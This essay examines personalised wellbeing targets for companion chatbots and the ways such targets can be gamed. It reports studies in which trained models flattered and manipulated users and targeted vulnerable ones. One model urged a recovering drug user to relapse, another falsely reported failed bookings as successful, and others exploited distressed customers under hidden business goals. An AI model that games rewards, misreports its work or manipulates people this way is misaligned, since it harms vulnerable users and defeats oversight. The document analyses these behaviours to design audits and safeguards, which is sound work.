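PRISM-X asked each user to talk to four models and rate them without knowing which was which. One model was tuned to that user's own earlier ratings and another to all users' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the personal version 5.8 points above the untuned model and the pooled version 4.3 points above it, so tuning to the individual added only about 1.5 points. Both tuned models were also more flattering and relationship-seeking than the others. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests, although the traits may do harm in the long run.

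None of these projects tested whether a personalised reward model improves wellbeing. Emotional wellbeing was one of the four conversation topics in PRISM-X, but participants rated the conversations rather than how their lives were going. A reward model that predicted each person's preferences perfectly could still train a chatbot to flatter each user in the way they like most.

Trials of chatbots that personalise replies in other ways come a little closer. In their trial of warm and cold models, Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants a version that could draw on earlier conversations. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had no detectable effect on social or emotional health but made people more inclined to see the AI as a friend.

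Akbulut and colleagues ran their own trial at Google DeepMind, in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on earlier conversations, one received a summary of a long questionnaire the participant had filled in, and one had no information about the participant. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or to their confidence in handling problems. People who used the version with memory or the one with no information ended the week less comfortable asking other people for advice, but the researchers did not see this decline among those who used the questionnaire version.

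They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire may feel more like a machine and so less like a replacement for a friend. That is speculative, and how comfortable people are with asking may not show whether they actually ask. But the result is a reason to test each method of personalisation separately, since the methods may affect offline contact differently.

### A mode trained for long-term wellbeing

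Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible chatbot mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing, and that people should opt in to it. The ordinary mode would stay as it is, because immediate preferences are a reasonable guide when someone wants a summary or working code.

Anderson and colleagues mainly object that raters judge answers too early. Someone who keeps asking what a date's silence means may like to hear that the date is probably busy. Each answer does little harm, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the relationship, and rating a single answer wouldn't reveal this. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their wellbeing didn't improve.

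In the proposed mode, users would pick a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the chatbot disagrees, it would briefly explain why, citing evidence or the user's stated goals. The user could overrule it, change their goals or switch roles.

To check whether the mode works, providers would ask consenting users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards a goal. They would use the answers for testing first, and for training only where researchers had validated them. Because follow-ups are slow, Anderson and colleagues also suggest signals that are easier to collect. Developers could score each reply on features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, or train a model to predict the outcome from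 part of a conversation. The most resource-intensive method would compare whole conversations by their later outcomes.

Delayed follow-ups are clearly better than a thumbs-up, but a few weeks is too short to show whether a mourner is recovering or a young man is losing touch with his friends. The mode could also misjudge atypical users if a provider trains it on everyone's answers together, because the model will learn what helped the typical person who opted in. A chatbot coach might then urge a contented autistic man to see more people because that advice had helped most users. Rewarding progress towards his own goals, instead of a general life-satisfaction score, would reduce this risk.

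One objection Anderson and colleagues address is that long-term measurement is too noisy and too intrusive. They accept that measurement is difficult, but argue that the alternative is to optimise for proxies such as engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone auditing the results. They ask for follow-ups that are voluntary, collect little data and protect privacy.

This is a good answer for a short questionnaire. It is less convincing for another part of their proposal, in which the chatbot monitors for patterns such as rising distress, disrupted sleep or reliance on it for ordinary decisions. Finding these patterns requires continually analyzing private conversations, and isolated people are likely to set off many of the false alarms. The proposed response is at least mild, since the chatbot would slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different mode,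 before suggesting anything stronger.

Another objection is that a chatbot trained for wellbeing would impose its makers' values. Anderson and colleagues answer that users choose the role, see the reasons for disagreement and can leave at any time. They concede that defaults, labels and wording can still steer people, and they want audits to cover these too. But this freedom also limits how many people the mode can protect. A man who is withdrawing from his friends may never choose a coach, or may switch to the concierge when the coach mentions them.

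They also argue that adding menus and reminders to an unchanged model would not get the same result, because a model trained for approval would keep working against those features. The complete mode is still a proposal, and nobody has tested it. A provider could test it by offering it to a random half of the people who ask for it and comparing the two halves a year later.

### Measuring the effect on one person

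A company could set any of these targets more easily if it could measure how chatbot use affects a particular person. Medical researchers measure individual effects with n-of-1 trials, in which one person switches repeatedly between treatments in a random order. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, explains that the result is an average over periods in one person's life rather than over people.

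A chatbot user might alternate between weeks with her usual hour of use and weeks without it. A coin toss should decide the order within each pair of weeks, because otherwise the weeks without the chatbot might always coincide with her daughter's fortnightly visits. Her average wellbeing in the weeks without the hour, minus her average in the weeks with it, estimates how cutting down affects her.

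Wellbeing also goes up and down for other reasons. Suppose this weekly noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each week is independent of the others. The standard error, which indicates how far the estimate is likely to be from the truth, is then:

standard error = 1.5 × √(1/n + 1/n), where n is the number of weeks of each kind

With four weeks of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 1.5 × √(2/4) = 1.06. A woman who really loses 1.0 point when she cuts down could easily get an estimate of no change or of a 2-point loss.

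Suppose the company acts only when an estimate is at least two standard errors from zero. An effect of −1.0 reaches that threshold when the standard error is 0.5, which takes 18 weeks of each kind, or 36 weeks in all. Even then, about half the women with this effect would get an estimate too close to zero for the company to act. To detect the effect in four out of five of them, the company would need about 37 weeks of each kind, or nearly a year and a half in all. For a typical user who gains 0.2 points from cutting down, the effect would reach the two-standard-error threshold only after 450 weeks of each kind, or more than 17 years in all.

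Real conditions are less convenient than this calculation assumes. *Randomization Inference When N Equals One* (2023) notes that most such designs need a treatment that starts and stops working quickly and a person whose baseline stays roughly constant. A new widow's baseline may change every month. If a chatbot gradually weakens someone's social skills, alternate weeks won't show it. They may also exaggerate the harm of cutting down, because someone attached to a chatbot may miss it badly in every week off but would get used to a lasting change. The user also always knows which kind of week it is, so their expectations may affect their answers.

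Daza describes a study that shows how fragile the results can be. Over eight three-day periods, two researchers tested on themselves whether a short night's sleep raised their blood sugar, using a sensor that took a reading about every 14 minutes. Only one of them provided enough data, and the effect it first showed was no longer detectable after the team adjusted its model. Testing how friendship affects wellbeing would be harder, because wellbeing is much harder to measure than blood sugar and friendship takes much longer than sleep to have an effect.

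The trial can also harm the person it is meant to help. A woman who is a point worse off without the chatbot would have to go without it for 18 weeks to find that out.

### When other people's data hide the exception

Statisticians often improve a noisy personal estimate by combining it with data from other people. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) calls this borrowing strength from other individuals. Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021), in *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials*, distinguish a naive estimate, which uses only one person's data, from a shrunken estimate, which moves towards the population mean. In a simple version:

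shrunken estimate = population mean + weight × (naive estimate − population mean)

weight = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + standard error²)

In the earlier example, where 95% of users gain 0.2 points from cutting down and 5% lose a full point, the population mean is +0.14 and the variance between people is 0.068. After four weeks of each kind, the squared standard error is 1.125, so the weight is 0.068 ÷ (0.068 + 1.125), or 0.057. Suppose a woman's own data show an effect of −1.0, which matches her true effect. Her shrunken estimate is about +0.07, so the company would advise her to cut down, even though she loses a full point by doing so.

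Moving everyone's estimate towards the mean reduces the total error, because after so few weeks most people with an estimate of −1.0 are typical users who happened to have some bad weeks. Only about 9% belong to the group harmed by cutting down. But the adjustment makes estimates less accurate for the people who differ most from the rest.

The formula also approximates individual effects with a normal distribution, but the example has two distinct groups. As a result, the formula still understates the harm after the data have become clear. The table shows what happens if the woman's own estimate stays at −1.0.

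| Weeks of each kind | Standard error | Shrunken estimate | Chance that she is in the harmed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 | +0.07 | 9% |
| 18 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 48% |
| 66 | 0.26 | −0.43 | Over 99% |

A company could do better by comparing her with similar people. Suppose half of all isolated users belong to the harmed group. The mean effect among isolated users is then −0.4 and the variance between them is 0.36, so the same eight weeks of data give a shrunken estimate of about −0.55. But the company can use this method only if it knows that she is isolated and has already studied enough isolated users to know their average.

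### Whose goal counts

Since individual effects take so long to measure, a company will mostly have to rely on what users say they want. This assumes that people want what is good for them, which philosophers have long questioned. Jon Elster illustrated the problem with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Someone who stops wanting something because they can't have it has formed an adaptive preference.

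Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair lives in a flat without a lift and hasn't been able to get to her choir for three years. She now says she no longer cares about it and that an evening with her chatbot is all she wants. A chatbot that aims at her stated goal would count every such evening as a success. According to the adaptive preference argument, her contentment reflects her lack of options, so satisfying her wish doesn't show that her life is going well. A better target would include things she has stopped asking for.

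The argument also partly applies to people who say they prefer solitude, since years of being misunderstood can contribute to that preference. A chatbot can also influence the goals people report, so wanting to talk to it more is not independent evidence that the conversation is good for them.

Disability scholars, including the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, object that people use this argument to overrule disabled people. If a disabled woman says she is unhappy, others take this as proof that her life is bad, but if she says she is happy, they conclude that she has adapted to a bad life. Since nothing she says could change their minds, their conclusion must come from what they already believed about disability.

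Everyone also adapts to what is possible. A man who gave up hope of becoming a concert pianist and now enjoys teaching has changed his wishes to fit his circumstances, but nobody concludes he is mistaken about his own life. To treat the disabled woman differently, a company would need evidence about her, not just the fact that she has fewer options than most people. The same applies to the autistic man with a sister and two close friends, who may simply like the life he has.

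Even if the objection is right, adaptation can still happen, and the chatbot can often check for it without overruling anyone. It could tell the woman that the choir now also meets in an accessible hall and offer to help her arrange transport. If she accepts, her lack of interest probably came from the stairs and the distance. If she declines, her preference deserves more trust than it did when she had no choice, although people also turn down offers out of habit or fear, so the chatbot might reasonably mention the choir again in a few months. This check only works if the accessible hall exists and she has a way to get there.

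## How personal targets can be gamed

A chatbot might help a woman return to singing by telling her about an accessible choir. It might instead persuade her that she never needed the choir, which is easier than arranging transport. If the reward depends on whether she says she has what she wants, both replies can score equally well.

Gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. A model can do this without intending to deceive, and providers and users can do it too. A personal target can be gamed in more ways than a fixed limit, because it depends on things a conversation can change, such as the user's answers, starting point and goals.

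### Swaying what the user reports

Suppose a widower's target is his own rating of his week, from 0 to 10. The chatbot asks for the rating on Sunday, at the end of a friendly conversation, just after telling him how much brighter he sounds. He answers 8, but on Monday he would have told his daughter 5. Training the chatbot on his Sunday ratings makes it more likely to compliment him before asking, even though his week was no better.

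Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, call this social reward hacking. An AI uses social cues to shape what a user wants or perceives, in ways that bring short-term reward but harm long-term wellbeing. Their examples include flattery and Replika chatbots that discouraged users from deleting the app. They also suggest that people who feel close to an AI may feel indebted to it or want to please it. For that reason, the widower might answer 8 instead of 5 to avoid seeming ungrateful.

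*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on this problem. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, talk to simulated users who wanted therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice on risky choices or answers to political questions. In most settings, another copy of Llama played the users and rated replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

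In the therapy chats, simulated users described problems such as gambling, drinking or social isolation. When all of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage harmful behaviour. The researchers then mixed two kinds of user. Background notes implied that some were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and that others were independent. Only the first group rewarded harmful replies.

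Even when only 2% of users were overdependent, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving well with the other 98%. The effect showed little sign of weakening as their share shrank. The two kinds of user liked different replies, so treating everyone alike would have earned the model a lower reward.

A version trained with 10% overdependent users answered the same question differently depending on how the notes described the user. A man who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether to take a little to get through his shifts. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him to take the drug. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it reminded him of the consequences and offered to help him plan the week without it. The researchers had asked this version to write out its reasons before replying,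 and with the dependent man it wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy." Williams and colleagues acknowledge that such written reasons may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply.

The model learned just as readily when the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue as when notes called the user gullible. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to tell users apart by what they said later. With equal numbers of each kind, 75% of its conversations with overdependent users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with independent users. A model trained this way can therefore also harm people it has misjudged.

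The remedies the researchers tried worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tested four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, the model trained without a filter learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. With a filter, it instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

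Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did not detect the problem. When 2% of therapy users were overdependent, the trained model scored about the same on these tests as the original model. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's test scores but did not fix its behaviour.

These results show what a model can learn from a reward, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers simulated the users and designed some to reward harmful replies. Llama-3-8B is small and old by current standards, although harmful behaviour also increased in the Gemma-2 family, including a version with 27 billion parameters. The reward represented thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings after one or two exchanges. A monthly wellbeing score would be harder to influence, although a chatbot would have a month of conversations in which to do it.

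### What later work has added

Research with real users supports part of this result. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In a randomised test on live traffic, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline but scored 16% lower on helpfulness. Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, and the model began to end conversations for no reason. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

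The study shows that a model can game real people's reactions, but it didn't test whether the model treated vulnerable users differently. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so a similar reward would probably have its greatest effect on the conversations that matter most to isolated people.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and found that conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Still, the result makes it more plausible that some real users reward replies that are bad for them, as Williams and colleagues had to assume.

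Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested newer models, giving them a business goal through instructions instead of training. In one example, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a business goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. With hidden instructions to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

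Across 540 invented decisions, 14 of 15 models pushed the business's choice, and 12 exploited customers' distress or lack of money to do so. In the nine open models, a hidden goal raised exploitation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. It made no detectable difference whether customers said they had nobody to talk to. That is mildly reassuring about isolated people, but the models answered only single questions about purchases, which is very different from providing a year of companionship.

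The models also varied greatly. GPT-6.1-sol followed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, while the newest Gemini model tested was among the most exploitative. We can therefore no longer assume that all models behave like Llama-3-8B, or that newer ones behave better. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether GPT-6.1-sol would still resist if developers trained it on a reward that favoured exploitation.

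A sensible safeguard for the widower is to have someone other than the chatbot ask him at a random time how his week went, and to keep his answers out of training. A compliment from the chatbot on Sunday evening would then not increase its training reward. But if months of conversation with it have convinced him that he is thriving, he will tell an interviewer the same thing. The company would have to compare his answers with other evidence, such as whether he still sees his friends.

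### Lowering the baseline

When a company measures progress from a starting point, the score can rise because the start was low:

progress = later score − baseline

Suppose a woman would normally rate her life 6 out of 10. In her first week, the chatbot keeps asking what is missing from it, and she gives a 4. Two months later she is back to 6, and the company records a gain of 2 points. Targets for time spent with the chatbot can be gamed in the same way. A chatbot that encourages her to talk for two hours a day in the first month can later bring her down to an hour and a half. The company would record a 25% reduction, although she might have settled at one hour without the encouragement.

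A model could learn to lower a user's baseline only if it talks to the user while the company is setting that baseline, and if training links those early conversations to the later score. Williams and colleagues rewarded conversations of one or two exchanges and used no baseline, so their experiment couldn't have shown this behavior. A provider can also get a low baseline by measuring new users when they sign up, since people often look for support in a bad week.

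A company could measure each user's baseline wellbeing before their first conversation, then compare their progress with that of similar people who use a version without personal targets. This would remove most of the false gain from the average, but it can't show how much of any one person's gain is real. It also doesn't help with people who have talked to a chatbot for years, because nobody knows how they would have answered the baseline questions if they had never used one.

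### Steering users towards easier goals

A woman who wants to see her sister twice a month may often miss that target, but she will nearly always meet a new one if the chatbot gradually persuades her that an occasional text is enough. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls a version of this "preference laundering", in which a system's own objectives become part of what its users want. The paper gives this warning even though it argues for personalised models.

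Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, explain why a reward can encourage this. Standard methods assume that the user's preferences stay the same. Carroll and colleagues let them change in response to what the AI does, which means someone has to choose whose preferences count, those of the person at the start or those of the person she becomes:

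real-time score = sum of each step's value, judged by the user's preferences at that step

initial score = sum of each step's value, judged by the user's preferences at the start

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them. The first exposure scores −100 but turns him into a believer, so each later one scores +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, exposing him at each of H steps gives a total real-time score of −100 + 100 × (H − 1), which is positive whenever H is more than 2. An AI trained on the real-time score would therefore convert Bob, even though he would have objected at the start.

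The same calculation applies to the example of the sister. Suppose the woman scores 10 points for each month she meets her goal, and she has a 40% chance of managing two visits. Her expected score is 4 points a month. If the chatbot spends the first month talking her into the easier goal, she scores 0 that month, but she then has a 95% chance of success and her expected score rises to 9.5 points a month.

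| Period the reward covers | Keeps the original goal | Switches to the easier goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 | 0 |
| 2 months | 8 | 9.5 |
| 12 months | 48 | 104.5 |

The chatbot has no reason to change her goal if its reward covers only one month, but it has a strong reason if the reward covers a year. This complicates proposals to train chatbots on long-term outcomes. Judging replies over a longer period reduces the advantage of flattery that feels good for an evening, but it also gives the model time to benefit from changing what the user wants. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, a long enough period always creates some incentive to influence the user when the real-time score is the target. Shortening the period can create other incentives.

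Current methods may not be good enough to exploit such a long period. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, the training became unstable and did not make the model noticeably more harmful than training over one or two.

The obvious safeguard is to score the chatbot against the goal the woman first wrote down, so that talking her out of visiting her sister wouldn't raise its score. The drawback is what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. In their example, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a man who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking may go on encouraging those ways of thinking, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, a widow who asks in her first month not to be pushed to see people may want to be pushed by the tenth.

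A company could let users revise their goals on a separate page every few months, with the original wording in front of them. One persuasive conversation would then be less likely to change a goal, but the woman would still fill in the form after months of talking to the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each one either allowed unwanted influence or was so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing.

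### Sorting users into an exempt group

Some targets treat heavy use as good for certain users, so a chatbot can score better by getting a user classed as one of them. Suppose a company rewards its chatbot for shorter conversations with most people and longer ones with those who are content on their own. If the chatbot decides who is content, it can score well with a man who talks to it for three hours a day by getting him to leave sooner or by getting him classed as content. He will probably resist leaving, but he may readily agree when the chatbot suggests that he has always been happiest by himself.

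If the model classed a lonely autistic adult as content when he badly wants more company, the mistake would be serious, because every extra hour he spent with the chatbot would then count as a success.

The experiment by Williams and colleagues supports only part of this worry. Their model learned to recognise which users would reward which replies, even from an irrelevant clue such as a favourite colour. But the model couldn't change the group a user belonged to, so this does not show that a model would learn to relabel people.

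The company could have someone other than the model decide who qualifies for an exemption. The user might apply on a settings page, or a reviewer might ask whether he spends as much time with other people as he wants. The model would have less control over the result, though it could still influence what he tells the reviewer. Users who really are content would also have to justify their lives to a stranger. An exemption that expires after a few months would at least limit how long a mistake lasts.

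### Widening the group when heavy use pays

Providers can have a financial reason to decide that heavy use is good for people. In *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?*, Uğuz (2026) argues that AI companions may make emotional vulnerability profitable. Companions depend on engagement, and people who are grieving, isolated or mentally ill are more likely to form intense attachments and rely on them too much. A company that tries to increase engagement could therefore earn most from the people least able to resist, without choosing to target them. Uğuz compares this to indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

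Uğuz's paper is an opinion piece, and its evidence is weaker than its logic. It cites the Character.AI survey as finding that intense use makes people with few social ties lonelier, but the survey measured each person only once, so it can't show that the use caused the loneliness. Longer conversations also don't always earn the company more money. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra hour adds computing costs but no revenue that month. The argument is stronger if attached users are less likely to cancel.

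Han and colleagues provide some support for this. New users of Meta's chatbot whose rate of heart reactions was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because of their link with return visits. Hearts were also common in conversations where people bonded with the AI. These are correlations, but they show how a company looking for a sign of satisfaction can settle on one that favours emotional attachment.

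Many of the people on Uğuz's list are among those a uniform limit is most likely to misjudge. An exemption meant to protect them would let a company keep its most attached customers talking. Suppose a provider exempts users who score below 12 on the Lubben scale of social ties, and later raises the cut-off to 14. The man with many contacts and no confidant, who scores 12, would now qualify, as would the lonely student, who scores 13. The provider could defend the change by saying that the man has nobody to confide in, but that doesn't show that heavy use is good for him. The student might have made friends if the chatbot had kept encouraging her to.

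This is a prediction based on incentives, and researchers have not observed it so far. To guard against it, a provider could publish the group's definition and size and let an outside body approve any change. That body would still depend largely on the provider's data. It would also have to judge whether the group grew because the definition was loosened or because more isolated people began using the service, since a service that becomes known for helping them will attract more.

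### How uniform targets compare

Both personal and uniform targets can be gamed. If a company rewards a model for users' reports of offline contact, the model can coax people into saying they went out. Users can also make the same claim unprompted to avoid a lecture. If a rule counts only continuous use, people can split a long conversation into short sessions. A provider can also split a companion across two apps that track time separately.

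An advantage of a simple time target is that hours can be measured from usage logs rather than from users' reports, which can be swayed. But a model can still shorten conversations by making them worse. The version of Meta's chatbot that kept saying goodbye also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A company with a target for less use might have counted its abrupt endings as progress, although the model had only learned to imitate the moments when people leave heart reactions.

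| Route | Closest equivalent under a uniform target | What a personal target changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swaying reports | The model coaxes users to say they went out | Tactics can differ between users, so averages hide them |
| Lowering the baseline | None under a fixed limit | Progress depends on a starting point that the model can affect |
| Easier goals | The provider chooses an easy proxy for everyone | The model can change a goal in private conversation |
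| Sorting users | The provider describes a companion as a work tool | The model can affect the rule that scores it |
| Widening the group | The provider lobbies for a higher limit | The provider can make the change internally |

Lowering a user's baseline and sorting users into groups are largely new ways to game a target, because a fixed limit has no personal baseline and treats everyone as one group. Changing goals is an older problem, but the pressure now falls on the user's wishes instead of the company's choice of proxy. Reports can be swayed and definitions can be self-serving under any target, but personal targets make both harder to detect. To check a personal target, an official would need to know what the chatbot should have done for that particular user, which isn't necessary for checking a timed reminder. Uniform targets are therefore easier to enforce, though not necessarily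 more accurate.

### What the safeguards would catch

Keeping some wellbeing measures out of training would help most with reports that the chatbot has swayed, because the model can't learn to raise an answer that never affects its reward. A company may still use these measures to choose between versions, and it will tend to pick the ones that influence the answers most. But this selection pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta's chatbot, whereas training a single version took about 10,000 steps.

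Limits that apply regardless of a user's personal goals would reduce the damage from gaming but wouldn't prevent it. A company could forbid its model to encourage drug use or theft, whatever the user says they want, and cap spending on companions. Such rules would have blocked the reply to the man who was trying to stay off methamphetamine. They would do less against a chatbot that gently talks people out of their plans. Because they apply to everyone, they work best against things that harm nearly everyone. A fixed cap on hours would again misjudge people who do well with heavy use.

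Letting someone other than the model decide on exemptions would make it harder for the model to relabel people. But if that person works for the provider, this would not address the provider's wish to widen the exempt group.

Audits by group are essential for detecting the kind of harm that Williams and colleagues found. Suppose a model behaves badly with every overdependent user, and they make up 2% of users. A random sample of 100 users' conversations would contain two bad cases on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). If auditors sampled 100 overdependent users instead, all 100 would be bad cases.

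But auditors have to know which group to examine. They could open pairs of accounts that differ in one detail, such as a recent bereavement, and compare the replies. This would miss any clue they hadn't thought of, and the experiment with favourite colours shows that a model can use almost any detail. Automated detectors have a similar weakness. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, a detector ranked an exploitative reply above an ordinary sales pitch 84% of the time when its training covered all four customer situations studied, and 73% of the time for a situation left out of training. Guessing would give 50%. Bereavement and disability were not among the four situations.

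Counting manipulative replies also doesn't measure how much they change people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) therefore measured the two separately, in experiments on health, finance and public policy in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study had 10,101 participants and found that a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how successful its manipulation was.

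None of these safeguards handles a slow change in what people want well. A provider could look for such a change by giving personal targets to a random half of the users who ask for them and comparing everyone's goals a year later. If 30% of those with personal targets had given up a goal of seeing more people, compared with 15% of the rest, the targets probably caused about half of the abandoned goals in the first group. The comparison would not show which users had given up because of the chatbot.
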